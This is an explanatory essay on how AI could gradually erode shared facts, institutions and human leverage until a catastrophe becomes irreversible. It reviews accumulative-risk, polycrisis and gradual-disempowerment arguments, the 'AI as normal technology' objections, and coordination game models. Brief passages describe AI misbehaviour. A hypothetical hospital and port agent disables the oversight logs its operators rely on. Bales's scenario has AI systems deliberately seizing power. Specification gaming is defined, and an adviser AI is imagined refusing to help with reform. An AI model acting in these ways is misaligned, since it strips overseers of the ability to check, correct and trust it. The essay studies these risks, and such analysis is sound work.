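# Loss of Shared Reality and Human Agency as a Route to AI Catastrophe

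## Shared facts, institutions and the ability to act together

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence could cause a permanent catastrophe without any machine seizing power. In their account, AI gradually changes what people believe and whom they trust, and the institutions that settle disputes and correct mistakes weaken, until society loses the ability to save itself. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes the more familiar "decisive" risk, an abrupt event, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken a society until a shock makes it collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critically reviews related work on "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's roles in the economy, culture and the state.

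These arguments rest on the observation that people who cannot agree on what is happening find it hard to respond together. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, treat access to reliable information as crucial to collective action in a crisis such as a pandemic. Showing how a failure to act together could lead to a permanent catastrophe takes much more argument and requires defining some terms.

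### The terms

*Shared reality* is the body of facts that most members of a society accept and know that others accept. Supporters of two football clubs may argue for years over a penalty and still agree on the final score, and each side knows the other accepts it. The league table depends on that agreement. People can share a reality while liking and wanting different things.

*Common knowledge*, a stricter notion from philosophy and game theory, requires that everyone knows something, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may each think that no one else knows. Once someone says it aloud in front of the others, they can all go for coffee without anyone worrying about being the only one absent.

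Expectations about what other people believe can also do harm. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes how false rumours about the British lender Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp in 2019 and prompted withdrawals, although the bank was solvent. Even a customer who disbelieved the rumours would have had a reason to withdraw her money if she expected enough others to believe them.

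*Epistemic infrastructure* is the institutions and practices, such as courts, science, archives and the press, that a society uses to check, store and pass on claims. For example, a house buyer and the bank that lends her the money both rely on the land registry instead of investigating every past owner themselves.

*Collective agency* is the ability of a large group to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry it out, including undoing earlier decisions. A town exercises it when the council makes the high street one-way, hears from shopkeepers that trade has fallen, and changes the street back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a society may keep its machines and experts and still be unable to mobilise them. In their view, agency depends on whether people can still challenge important decisions and revise the arrangements under which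 AI operates, not on whether people supervise everything.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A satellite-navigation system finds routes better than most drivers but does nothing else, while an AGI could plan a delivery round, negotiate with the customer, keep the accounts and learn a different job.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what people want of it. A hospital with a target for short waits in its emergency department might meet the target by keeping patients outside in ambulances, where their wait is not counted, without treating them any sooner. AI systems can also follow the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this specification gaming.

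Kasirzadeh follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an *existential catastrophe* as human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A decline that humanity could recover from would not qualify, even if it were severe.

### Five links

With these terms the claim becomes a chain:

1. AI changes what people believe and whom they trust.
2. Shared reality shrinks.
3. Institutions lose competence, legitimacy or both.
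4. Society can no longer detect and correct serious errors.
5. The loss becomes permanent, or leaves a later shock unanswered.

Competence here means being able to do the job, as when a food inspectorate can still find a contaminated batch. Legitimacy means that people accept the inspectorate's orders even when they dislike them.

Each link can fail independently, and later sections test them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step in such a pathway does not automatically support the rest. AI could change many beliefs and still leave people with more in common, if they consult similar systems and get similar answers (a danger of its own where the answers are wrong). *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes "atomisation" as its most extreme possibility, in which communities of belief break up into isolated pairs of one person and one AI, each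 pair with its own standards of evidence. It also describes a path on which law, economy and culture reorganise around new commitments and people agree on common criteria again.

Institutions can work even when people disagree about facts. Courts, for example, exist to resolve such disagreements. If one institution fails, another, such as a newspaper or a foreign regulator, may catch the error. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that seemingly separate arrangements can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or information sources. Five watchdogs that use the same AI model for their analysis might all miss the same fault. A society that misses serious errors for one decade may still correct them in the next.

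A scenario can be unlikely as a whole even when every step in it sounds likely. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier steps had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the power of five).

The calculation leaves out other routes to failure, though. An agency that hands its analysis to an AI system and lets its own experts go loses competence even if the public agrees about everything. Shared reality also doesn't have to shrink very far. Seger's *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (2023) bases its case for treating the subject as a global catastrophic risk on the argument that a society needs more "epistemic security" as the risks it faces become harder to manage. Seger's *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026) defines the term as a society's collective ability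 to produce and deal in reliable information. A society could therefore fall below the level it needs even if its information stayed as good as ever.

Experts sometimes combine several causal claims into one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured poll in repeated rounds) of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote: "Without consensus reality, you can't have functioning markets, democracies, or international law." That may be true if consensus vanished entirely, but the participant does not say how much consensus markets and courts need. Both have long operated among people who disagree bitterly about basic facts.

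### Worse politics, recoverable catastrophe, irreversible loss

The erosion of shared facts and institutions could have very different outcomes. It might only make politics worse, with more bitter elections and more policy mistakes that the next election or reform could correct. It might contribute to a catastrophe that kills or impoverishes vast numbers of people but from which the survivors recover. Or it might help cause an irreversible loss, which is the only one of these outcomes that is existential.

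Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population. Their historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. They consider such catastrophes recoverable, and include among them a scenario in which AI-powered disinformation fractures shared reality and democratic institutions fail. They cite an argument that a collapse with no later rebuilding is possible but extremely improbable.

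Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than earlier ones, but a weaker reason to think that the survivors could never rebuild, which the existential claim depends on.

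Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent endpoints: extinction, a collapse that leaves people alive but unable to restore a viable civilisation, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence, which could come about amid material prosperity. They then separate two ways of arriving at any of them. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *E* any of the permanent endpoints, and *Q* the probability of avoiding all of them once the catastrophe has happened. Then

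P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures, but suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe had a 10 per cent chance of happening and humanity then had a 95 per cent chance of avoiding permanent loss. The first term would be 0.5 per cent. The second term covers cases in which people lose their say over the future without a disaster, so evidence that humanity would recover from disasters does not reduce it. Claims about either term need strong evidence. A society that has not recovered by a given date may still do so, and anyone who claims that a loss is permanent needs to explain what rules out every realistic way to recover.

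### A disputed warning

A hypothetical emergency shows how the links might connect. A national AI testing institute announces that a widely used AI agent, which schedules staff and orders supplies for hospitals, ports and power companies, sometimes switches off the logs operators use to check its work. The institute asks every operator to disconnect the agent within a week. The developer replies that the test was faulty.

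By evening, millions of people have asked their AI assistants whether to believe the warning, and the answers vary with the wording of the question and the user's history. Somebody releases a fabricated video in which the institute's director withdraws the finding. Some viewers believe it, while others learn it is fake and begin to doubt the genuine press conference too.

By Wednesday there is no version of events that most people accept and expect others to accept. This affects even those who have judged correctly. A hospital manager who believes the warning knows that disconnecting means a week of cancelled operations, and that it will protect little if her suppliers and the neighbouring hospitals stay connected. She would disconnect if she could count on them to do the same, but she cannot, so they all wait for one another.

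The dispute then reaches the institutions that should settle it. The institute has let go most of the staff who could examine such a system without AI, and it cannot repeat its test in time. A judge orders the developer to produce the logs, but no expert both sides trust can tell whether they are authentic. The minister orders a shutdown, and half the country sees the order as a partisan move.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. Here the institute has detected a fault, but the country is stuck on understanding it. The operators have forgotten how to run their services by hand, and nobody dares to use the off switch, although it works. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this kind of dependence can weaken an organisation's control even when it keeps its legal authority and physical access.

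The fault may prove minor, leaving the country with a bitter dispute and less trust than before. A cyberattack could also bring down the power grid a year later, and people could ignore the emergency instructions as they ignored the last ones, with many dying before the government restores order. Or the agent may spread further through public administration until the last people who could do the work without it retire and no later government can realistically take the work back.

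None of this had to happen. A second laboratory might have repeated the test by Tuesday, and the developer might have conceded. Automatic limits might have cut the agent off as soon as the logs stopped, before anyone understood why. The warning might also have been wrong. A well-functioning society would have found that out too, because collective agency includes correcting false alarms.

Parts of the story have precedents. Seger describes how official information came late after a 2024 attack in Southport, England, and fabricated stories about the attacker's identity filled the gap before riots broke out. Governments have begun to rehearse similar emergencies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet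 members in a scenario where criminals exploited a fictional, government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

Seger's workshops with 30 experts produced four hypothetical crises, including a banking panic and a legal system full of evidence that nobody can verify. She holds that the only reason the banking panic has not happened is that the necessary factors have not yet coincided. An equally possible explanation is that existing safeguards are better than the scenario assumes, and workshops cannot establish which is right.

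The outcome of the invented emergency depended on many people acting together. One response to that weakness is to give a single AGI the job of keeping civilisation safe and enough power to stop any rival, rather than rely on people to coordinate. Whether such a guardian could be built, or would be safe, is a separate question from whether the chain holds.

### How the evidence bears on the chain

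Controlled experiments provide the most direct evidence about belief and trust. Researchers randomly assign people to talk with an AI or do something else, then compare their opinions. This is the best way to establish cause, but it reveals little about effects on a whole society over years. Chatbot logs, social-media data and election records capture real-world behavior, but they seldom include a fair comparison, because people who rely heavily on a chatbot may have differed from everyone else before they started using it.

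The main evidence on the competence of institutions is case reports from courts and public bodies. Somebody has usually caught a failure that reaches a published report, so the report is also evidence that some check still works. Surveys record whom people trust, which facts they accept and what experts fear, but an expert's fear of an event is not an observation of it. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that all members of a group rely on one faulty source, and their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. Claims that a loss would be permanent rest mostly on scenario arguments, since nobody can observe in advance that a loss will last forever.

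Shared reality is hard to measure. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes several measures for future research, including the share of widely seen media with a verifiable origin, the effort needed to authenticate a claim, and "correction latency", the time a community needs to agree on whether an item is genuine. If researchers found correction latency increasing across many communities, they would have fairly direct evidence that people were losing the ability to agree on facts.

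## How gradual erosion could become irreversible: the scenario arguments

A community that takes longer every year to agree on whether a video is genuine has a serious problem, but it may still solve it. The problem could become an existential catastrophe only if something made the damage permanent, and researchers have proposed two ways this might happen. A weakened society might collapse and never rebuild. Or it might carry on, and even prosper, while people lose the leverage to change its course because governments and companies no longer depend on their votes, work or money. Past disasters provide a good deal of evidence about collapse but much less about lost leverage, since no society has yet run without human labour.

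### A weakened society and a final shock

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many ordinary AI systems, each doing limited damage, could together cause a collapse. The rival decisive hypothesis instead usually involves a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The standard example is a machine given the task of making paperclips, which seizes factories and energy supplies to make more paperclips.

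Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another, and describes four stages. A *perturbation*, such as a software bug or corrupted data in one AI model, starts the process. The disturbance then *propagates* through a network. Its effects amplify in a *cascade*, because one system's error becomes another's input or because the disturbance loops back and grows with each pass. Finally, the whole system reaches a threshold and undergoes a *transition*, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

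The two hypotheses differ in how these stages unfold. A superintelligence is a single source of disturbance with access to nearly every part of society, and nothing limits it the way a shortage of prey limits predators. In the accumulative case, disturbances come from many sources, and each affects only some sectors before they interact and reinforce one another. Society also corrects itself for a while, which Kasirzadeh's diagram shows as a zigzag of partial recoveries on the way to greater fragility.

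Her scenario for 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", describes the stages in more detail. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, personalised propaganda and fabricated evidence have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can no longer be sure that messages from friends are real. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Citizens censor themselves because somebody may be watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc.

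Civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. AI had already made markets unstable, and now they crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that efforts to restore order falter. Failures spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to mount a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

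The scenario introduces permanent collapse only at the end, when the blackouts hit a society that can no longer organise a response. It explains well why the response would fail in the first weeks, but not why the survivors would still be unable to rebuild fifty or five hundred years later. Kasirzadeh calls recovery extremely challenging and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but her definition of the accumulative hypothesis already includes the word "unrecoverable", and the scenario gives little support for it.

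Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the threshold lies. In response to the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, she calls for computer simulations to test how the harms interact, and for monitoring similar to how financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Until someone does this work, observers cannot tell a society close to the threshold from one in a bad decade, because the zigzag path includes both. She concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but this comparison gives readers who doubt both no reason to accept either.

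### Harms that make other harms worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, is most concrete about how one harm feeds another. Bales argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that these will interact, making the total damage much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales also claims that the total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to amount to one.

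The second claim rests mainly on the idea that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Rising inequality could break the social contract. Drawing on Peter Turchin and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Bales describes ambitious people who find no way into the elite and rally the discontented to overthrow it. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Wealthy people with private hospitals and gated communities might notice little of the harm and so do less about it. Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what the problem is. Loss of shared reality is only one of several ways a society could lose its capacity to act.

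Bales begins with a world much like the present one. Many states and companies hold power, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI resembles the hypothetical paperclip maximiser, which pursues its goal without limit. He describes three ways this world could reach catastrophe. First, power could become extremely concentrated, as a few rulers, companies or states use AI to enrich themselves, watch everyone else and field armies without human soldiers. Second, control could pass from people to AI systems in general, because groups that delegate to AI outcompete groups that refuse. Third, AI systems could deliberately seize power and succeed because a society in crisis failed to recognise the danger or agree on a response.

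Bales's claims about irreversibility are conditional. If elites use their power to keep it, he argues, their concentration of power might last for a very long time, and if control by AI persists, humanity loses the better futures it could have had. People might struggle to take control back from AI systems because elites benefit from the arrangement, any group that steps back alone falls behind, and people may have lost the skills to trace what is going wrong. The case for permanent dictatorship is weaker. Surveillance and autonomous weapons would help a ruler survive a revolt, but Bales does not show that the regime would also survive its rivals, its succession struggles and its own mistakes.

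He notices a tension in his argument, since the interacting harms weaken governments but a totalitarian government is very strong. He suggests that AI might weaken some states and strengthen others, or weaken a state until a coup succeeds and then strengthen the new rulers. Such rulers could even restore agreement about facts by deciding what everyone hears, but their subjects would have no collective agency.

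Bales claims only that this sequence is plausible enough to deserve study, and he compares the exercise to NASA's analysis of how a space mission might fail. He deliberately concentrates on bad outcomes. He mentions that AI may strengthen cyber defence more than attack, and that a dramatic accident may prompt regulation that prevents other harms, but he sets these possibilities aside. Anyone using his model to estimate a probability would have to include them. Kasirzadeh makes a stronger claim by ranking her hypothesis alongside the decisive one. "Gradual Disempowerment" goes further still, arguing that catastrophe would probably follow once society's main systems drift far enough from human interests, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

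### Losing the leverage to turn back

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, need neither a final shock nor a sudden jump in what AI can do. They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as the economy and the state serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
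3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

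Implicit control matters most, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Citizens can vote a government out, but they also staff its tax offices, drive its trains and serve in its army. A ruler who ignores their votes still has to worry about strikes, tax evasion and soldiers who refuse to shoot. Companies have to pay wages that workers will accept, and workers influence what companies make by spending those wages. If AI systems did all this work, people might keep the formal rights to vote and to choose what they buy, but powerful people would lose their main reasons to respect those rights.

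The argument extends to the state, because a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or represented than one funded by taxes on their labour. States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, although they still need people to protect their rulers. A state with automated police and administration might not, and ordinary officials who refused to carry out an order would no longer be a danger to the person who gave it.

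Culture is the part of the argument closest to shared reality. Ideas, stories and customs have always needed people to pass them on, which put some limit on how much a culture could harm those people. The limit was never strict, as wars of religion show. It would weaken further if AI systems wrote much of what people read, kept them company and increasingly produced material for other AI systems. A belief could then spread widely because it held attention or suited a system's owner, even if it left people less able to recognise their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues infer this from how culture works in general. Experiments would have to show whether conversation with AI changes beliefs on the necessary scale.

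The economy, the state and culture can normally compensate for one another's failures. Workers who lose their bargaining power can turn to politics, and citizens whose politicians ignore them can start a newspaper or a movement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all three together. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying for laws that favour more automation, and a government that relies on those companies for revenue has a strong incentive to agree. If people get their news and advice from the companies' products, they may come to see the change as natural, or not notice it. Workers who turned to politics for help would then find that the same process had already weakened their influence there.

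In this account, people lose the ability to reverse course long before anyone dies of the consequences. Reversal takes money, political power and people who know how to run things without AI, and the process erodes all three. Reversal therefore becomes harder each year, until the people who want it lack the means, even if nobody resists them by force. Kulveit and colleagues add that human flourishing takes substantial resources, such as food and energy, and that disempowerment could therefore plausibly lead to extinction.

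The argument depends on people letting gradual disempowerment happen while they can still stop it. Competition is the main explanation for why they would. A firm that keeps its staff while its rivals automate may go bankrupt, and a country that holds back may fear its neighbours, so each has reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop. But governments have imposed child-labour laws and fishing quotas despite strong commercial pressure, usually after the damage became obvious. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to stop than overfishing if its early stages looked like prosperity.

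Some critics also think people may have less control to lose than the argument assumes. Even in a democracy, a majority of citizens cannot simply have a company's data centre switched off today, because the company has legal rights and courts to enforce them. Others suspect that institutions were in poor condition before AI arrived. Kulveit and colleagues say they are not claiming that present systems are just, only that AI threatens whatever service those systems now give people. That claim is enough for their argument, but a decline is hard to measure when nobody agrees on the starting level.

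### Little influence now, or none ever again

Evidence that people have less say than they used to does not establish that they have lost it for good. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore use separate quantities for the two claims. They write *H* for effective human agency at a given time, on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong. For the future they use a probability, written here as *Q*ₐ. If *F* is some hazardous process involving AI, then

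*Q*ₐ = P(people avoid a permanent loss of agency | *F*),

and the probability of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*ₐ.

For example, people in the occupied Netherlands in 1943 had almost no say over how Germany governed them, but they had good reason to hope that the occupation would end. Their *H* was low, but a comparable estimate of their chances of regaining influence would have been fairly high. Under the gradual argument, the opposite combination is more worrying. A rich democracy might hold free elections and obey the results while the last people who could run its power stations, courts and tax system without AI retired. Its *H* would look high even though *Q*ₐ might be falling every year.

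Sienicki and Sienicki describe how individually reasonable decisions could lead to permanent disempowerment. One office delegates a task to an AI because the AI does it better, other offices do the same, and together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions or change the rules. The disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Even a very low *H* therefore does not prove that it is permanent, and neither does a low *Q*ₐ, which is a forecast and could be wrong.

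Neither quantity comes with a way to measure it. Sienicki and Sienicki set no threshold for *H* and leave open whose influence should count. That choice matters a great deal in a society where a few hundred people have plenty of influence and everyone else has none. They also warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding different disasters as if they were independent. Suppose a process leaves a 95 per cent chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and a 90 per cent chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. The chance of avoiding both could be as low as 85 per cent, if the two never happen together, or as high as 90 per cent, if collapse occurs only in futures where people are also permanently disempowered.

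The scenario arguments share a weakness in explaining irreversibility. Automation, concentrated wealth and unreliable information are evidence about present conditions. Kasirzadeh, Bales, and Kulveit and colleagues all say much more about how influence or resilience could decline than about why nobody could ever restore it.

### Societies have recovered before

Propaganda, civil war and state failure have ruined many lives and governments, but they have never ended a large population's ability to organise itself again. Germany went through twelve years of Nazi propaganda and then total defeat, yet its western half was a stable democracy within about a decade. Rwanda rebuilt a working state after the 1994 genocide. Europe kept its towns, universities and law through the Black Death.

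Kasirzadeh replies that a collapse would spread further in today's interconnected world. This reply is stronger because West Germany rebuilt with outside help. Allied armies occupied the country, American money helped pay for its reconstruction, and foreign markets bought its exports. A worldwide collapse would leave no outsiders to help. But outside help affects how fast a society recovers more than whether it recovers, and the survivors of a modern collapse would inherit libraries, tools and metals that earlier societies lacked. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and that a recovery need not recreate today's institutions. The historical record is a serious obstacle to an argument that relies on collapse alone.

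Past recoveries are a weaker objection to the argument from lost leverage, because they depended on leverage. Rulers have repeatedly lost power when soldiers, officials or workers stopped cooperating. In Leipzig in October 1989, for example, the East German security forces did not fire on some 70,000 demonstrators, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which rulers no longer need this cooperation, so no past recovery shows what people could do there.

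The two routes to permanence also partly work against each other. A collapse severe enough to black out three continents would take down the data centres, chip factories and networks AI depends on. Any government that wanted food, order or an army afterwards would need people again, and people would regain the implicit control they had lost to automation. For both kinds of loss to happen together, AI would have to keep working for somebody while most of society collapsed. Bales comes closest to describing how this could happen, suggesting that a weakened state might fall to a coup whose leaders then use AI to secure their position.

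### Whether a catastrophe needs a decisive moment

Toby Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe Kasirzadeh uses, raises a different objection. In a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, he treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that together are bad, and says a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". If he is right, a slow accumulation of harms may raise the risk of an existential catastrophe but cannot be one.

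The dispute is partly about what "decisive" means. Kasirzadeh takes it to mean abrupt and large. An event can also be decisive because it settles the outcome, even if nobody notices at the time. A chess player may lose the game with a quiet pawn move on move 20 and not realise it until move 35. Any permanent loss has such a turning point in principle, because people could have prevented it at one time and could not later. On this reading, a gradual catastrophe contains a decisive moment, although historians might never agree on when it happened.

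In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the attack on the power grids is an obvious candidate for the moment when the decline becomes irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues offer no candidate, and Ord's insistence on such a moment is most useful in their case. Under his requirement, anyone who describes a slow decline has to say what changes when it stops being reversible. For example, the last competent staff might retire, or the last army unit that might have disobeyed might be replaced. It isn't enough to say that things kept getting worse. If the boundary is blurred, as it probably would be, the claim can still be true, but it becomes a claim that reversal gets harder over time, and it needs some explanation of why reversal would ever become too hard to achieve.

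### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society as fast or as completely as these scenarios assume. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is, and will remain for the foreseeable future, a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so takes neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as past technologies did, while institutions adapt.

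The prediction depends on distinguishing invention, innovation and diffusion. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation, which turns a method into a product. Diffusion includes early adoption, when individuals use AI to make simple apps, and the longer process of people adapting their habits and organisations to what the products can do. Narayanan stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. A hospital may therefore take many years to reorganise around an AI that has already passed medical exams.

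*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of this, including that benchmarks are a weak guide to real usefulness and that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate how far AI could change what it means to be human. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. AI agents have improved a great deal in that time, but whether any of them meets this test depends on how many mistakes an assistant can make and still count as working.

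A better reply is that slow diffusion does not contradict the gradual scenarios. Bales assumes a pace that people can follow, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper to show that disempowerment could happen without any abrupt jump in capability. What matters is whether society's ability to correct mistakes keeps up. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap,

*G*(*t*) = *C*(AI, *t*) − *C*(control, *t*),

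between what AI systems can bring about in the world and what institutions can do to understand, limit and stop them. The gap widens whenever the first term grows faster than the second, at any speed. They add that nobody has a common unit for the two terms, that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to say that slow change leaves time to adapt. Over thirty years there would be many elections, court cases and product failures, each an opportunity to correct something. But adaptation usually begins when somebody notices harm, and gradual disempowerment might cause little visible harm in its early decades. The disagreement is therefore about whether institutions would notice that they were losing control while services improved. A health service that still practises working without its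 AI every year would find out quickly if it no longer could, but if it had stopped practising, it would not find out until an emergency.

### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

Some critics accept that AI will spread widely but doubt that all of humanity would lose power if AI systems do what their users want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls scenarios of this kind of loss coherent but guesses that they are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that the dynamics could produce a frightening concentration of power, and also expects that power to end up with a few people or misaligned AI systems.

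The factor of ten is a guess, and nobody has a model that could test it. Most people would have lost their leverage in much the same way whether a few humans or none ended up in charge. The difference matters more for whether that loss is permanent. Human rulers quarrel, age and change their minds, and their heirs may want something else, so rule by a few people leaves some ways to recover that might not exist without human control.

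*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why handing decisions to AI should be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better on every count. This challenges the definition of the catastrophe as well as its likelihood. If existential catastrophe means a permanent decline in humanity's potential to thrive, people who thrive under good AI government have arguably not suffered one, even if they can never take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that calling permanent disempowerment existential involves a judgement about which kinds of influence matter. The best argument for human control is the practical one that people who hand over decisions can recover from being wrong about the AI only if they keep the power to revoke the arrangement.

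One proposed safeguard is to build "corrigible" AI, usually meaning AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes current technical plans as necessary but insufficient, while a commenter there argues that corrigibility would solve exactly this problem. Corrigibility would remove one obstacle, since no machine would resist a decision to reverse course, but somebody would still have to make that decision. If every company's AI obeys the company, and every company fears its competitors, the economy as a whole can still move in a direction that nobody chose.

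Critics have also suggested that aligned AI would warn people. Anyone worried about losing influence could ask a wise and honest AI whether it was happening and what to do, and they argue that a world with many such advisers would be unlikely to reach disaster without noticing. This is a strong argument against the scenario of a slow decline, which is dangerous because people don't notice it. Human experts have long given such warnings, but few people could consult one every day at almost no cost, as they could an AI.

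Defenders of the gradual scenario reply that it is unclear who would ask the question and what would happen after the answer. An AI adviser might say that the country is losing control and needs to reform its government completely, but then refuse to help with anything that looks like destabilising the state, because it was designed to behave well. A company director might believe a warning that automating her last department will weaken human influence, and automate anyway because her competitors are doing so. Even though the advice would be sound and widely known, she would have no reason to expect others to act on it if she did.

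Advisers might be able to supply that as well, for example by helping rival firms or governments draft an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. People would then need to trust one another's advisers as well as their own, and to know that the trust was mutual. That would be easier if they all consulted the same system, but then they would all be wrong whenever the system was wrong.

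## What formal models say about coordination and shared error

Formal models describe precisely the benefit and the danger of everyone consulting the same AI system. Their results depend heavily on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how strongly people trust an AI. The worked examples use illustrative numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates.

### Acting only if others will act

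In the invented emergency, operators who heard a public warning about an AI agent waited for one another to disconnect it. Suppose the operators are ten power companies, and the fault stops spreading only if all ten disconnect. Disconnecting costs each company 2, and each gains 5 if the fault stops spreading. A company that disconnects while another holds out loses 2. If *p* is the chance that the other nine all disconnect, a company expects to gain 5*p* − 2 by disconnecting, so it disconnects only if *p* is above 0.4.

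Suppose each company trusts the warning with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, and ignores it otherwise. The chance that the other nine all trust it is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. Every company that trusts the warning then disconnects, provided it expects other believers to do the same, so all ten disconnect about 60 per cent of the time. If the probability of trust falls only slightly, to 0.90, the chance that the other nine all trust the warning falls to about 0.39. That is just below 0.4, so no company disconnects, even if it trusts the warning, and the chance of a joint response drops from 60 per cent to zero.

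The drop is so sudden because success requires all ten companies to disconnect. If eight were enough, and the benefit went only to companies that disconnected, a company would put the chance of success at about 95 per cent even with trust at 0.90. Believers would keep acting until trust fell to about 0.68. Alternatively, a government could pay half the cost of disconnecting. Even with all ten required, each company would then need only a 20 per cent chance of success, which it would have as long as trust stayed above about 0.84.

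The companies in this example also decide separately. People already ask chatbots whether claims are true, and the ten companies might all ask the same AI about the warning. If each knows that the others will get the same answer, a company that sees the AI endorse the warning knows that the other nine have seen this too. All ten can act whenever the AI endorses the warning, even if it does so only 90 per cent of the time. But if it endorses a false alarm, all ten shut down unnecessarily.

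Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game is the classic example of people who know nearly enough about one another to act together but still fail to do so. In a simplified version, two companies gain 2 each if both act in an emergency. A company that acts alone, or when there is no emergency, loses 3, so acting in an emergency is worthwhile only if the other company is more than 60% likely to act too. Only the first company can see the emergency. When there is one, its computer automatically sends a message, the second company's computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a one in a hundred chance of being lost.

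If the second company receives nothing, it concludes that there is probably no emergency and waits. If the first company sends its message and hears nothing back, either the message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, with probability 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 0.503, because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. The first company therefore puts the chance that the second will act at 0.497 at most, and waits. A second company that has sent a reply and heard nothing more can reason the same way about the first, and the argument continues through any number of messages. After twenty confirmations both companies still wait, although both have known about the emergency since the first message.

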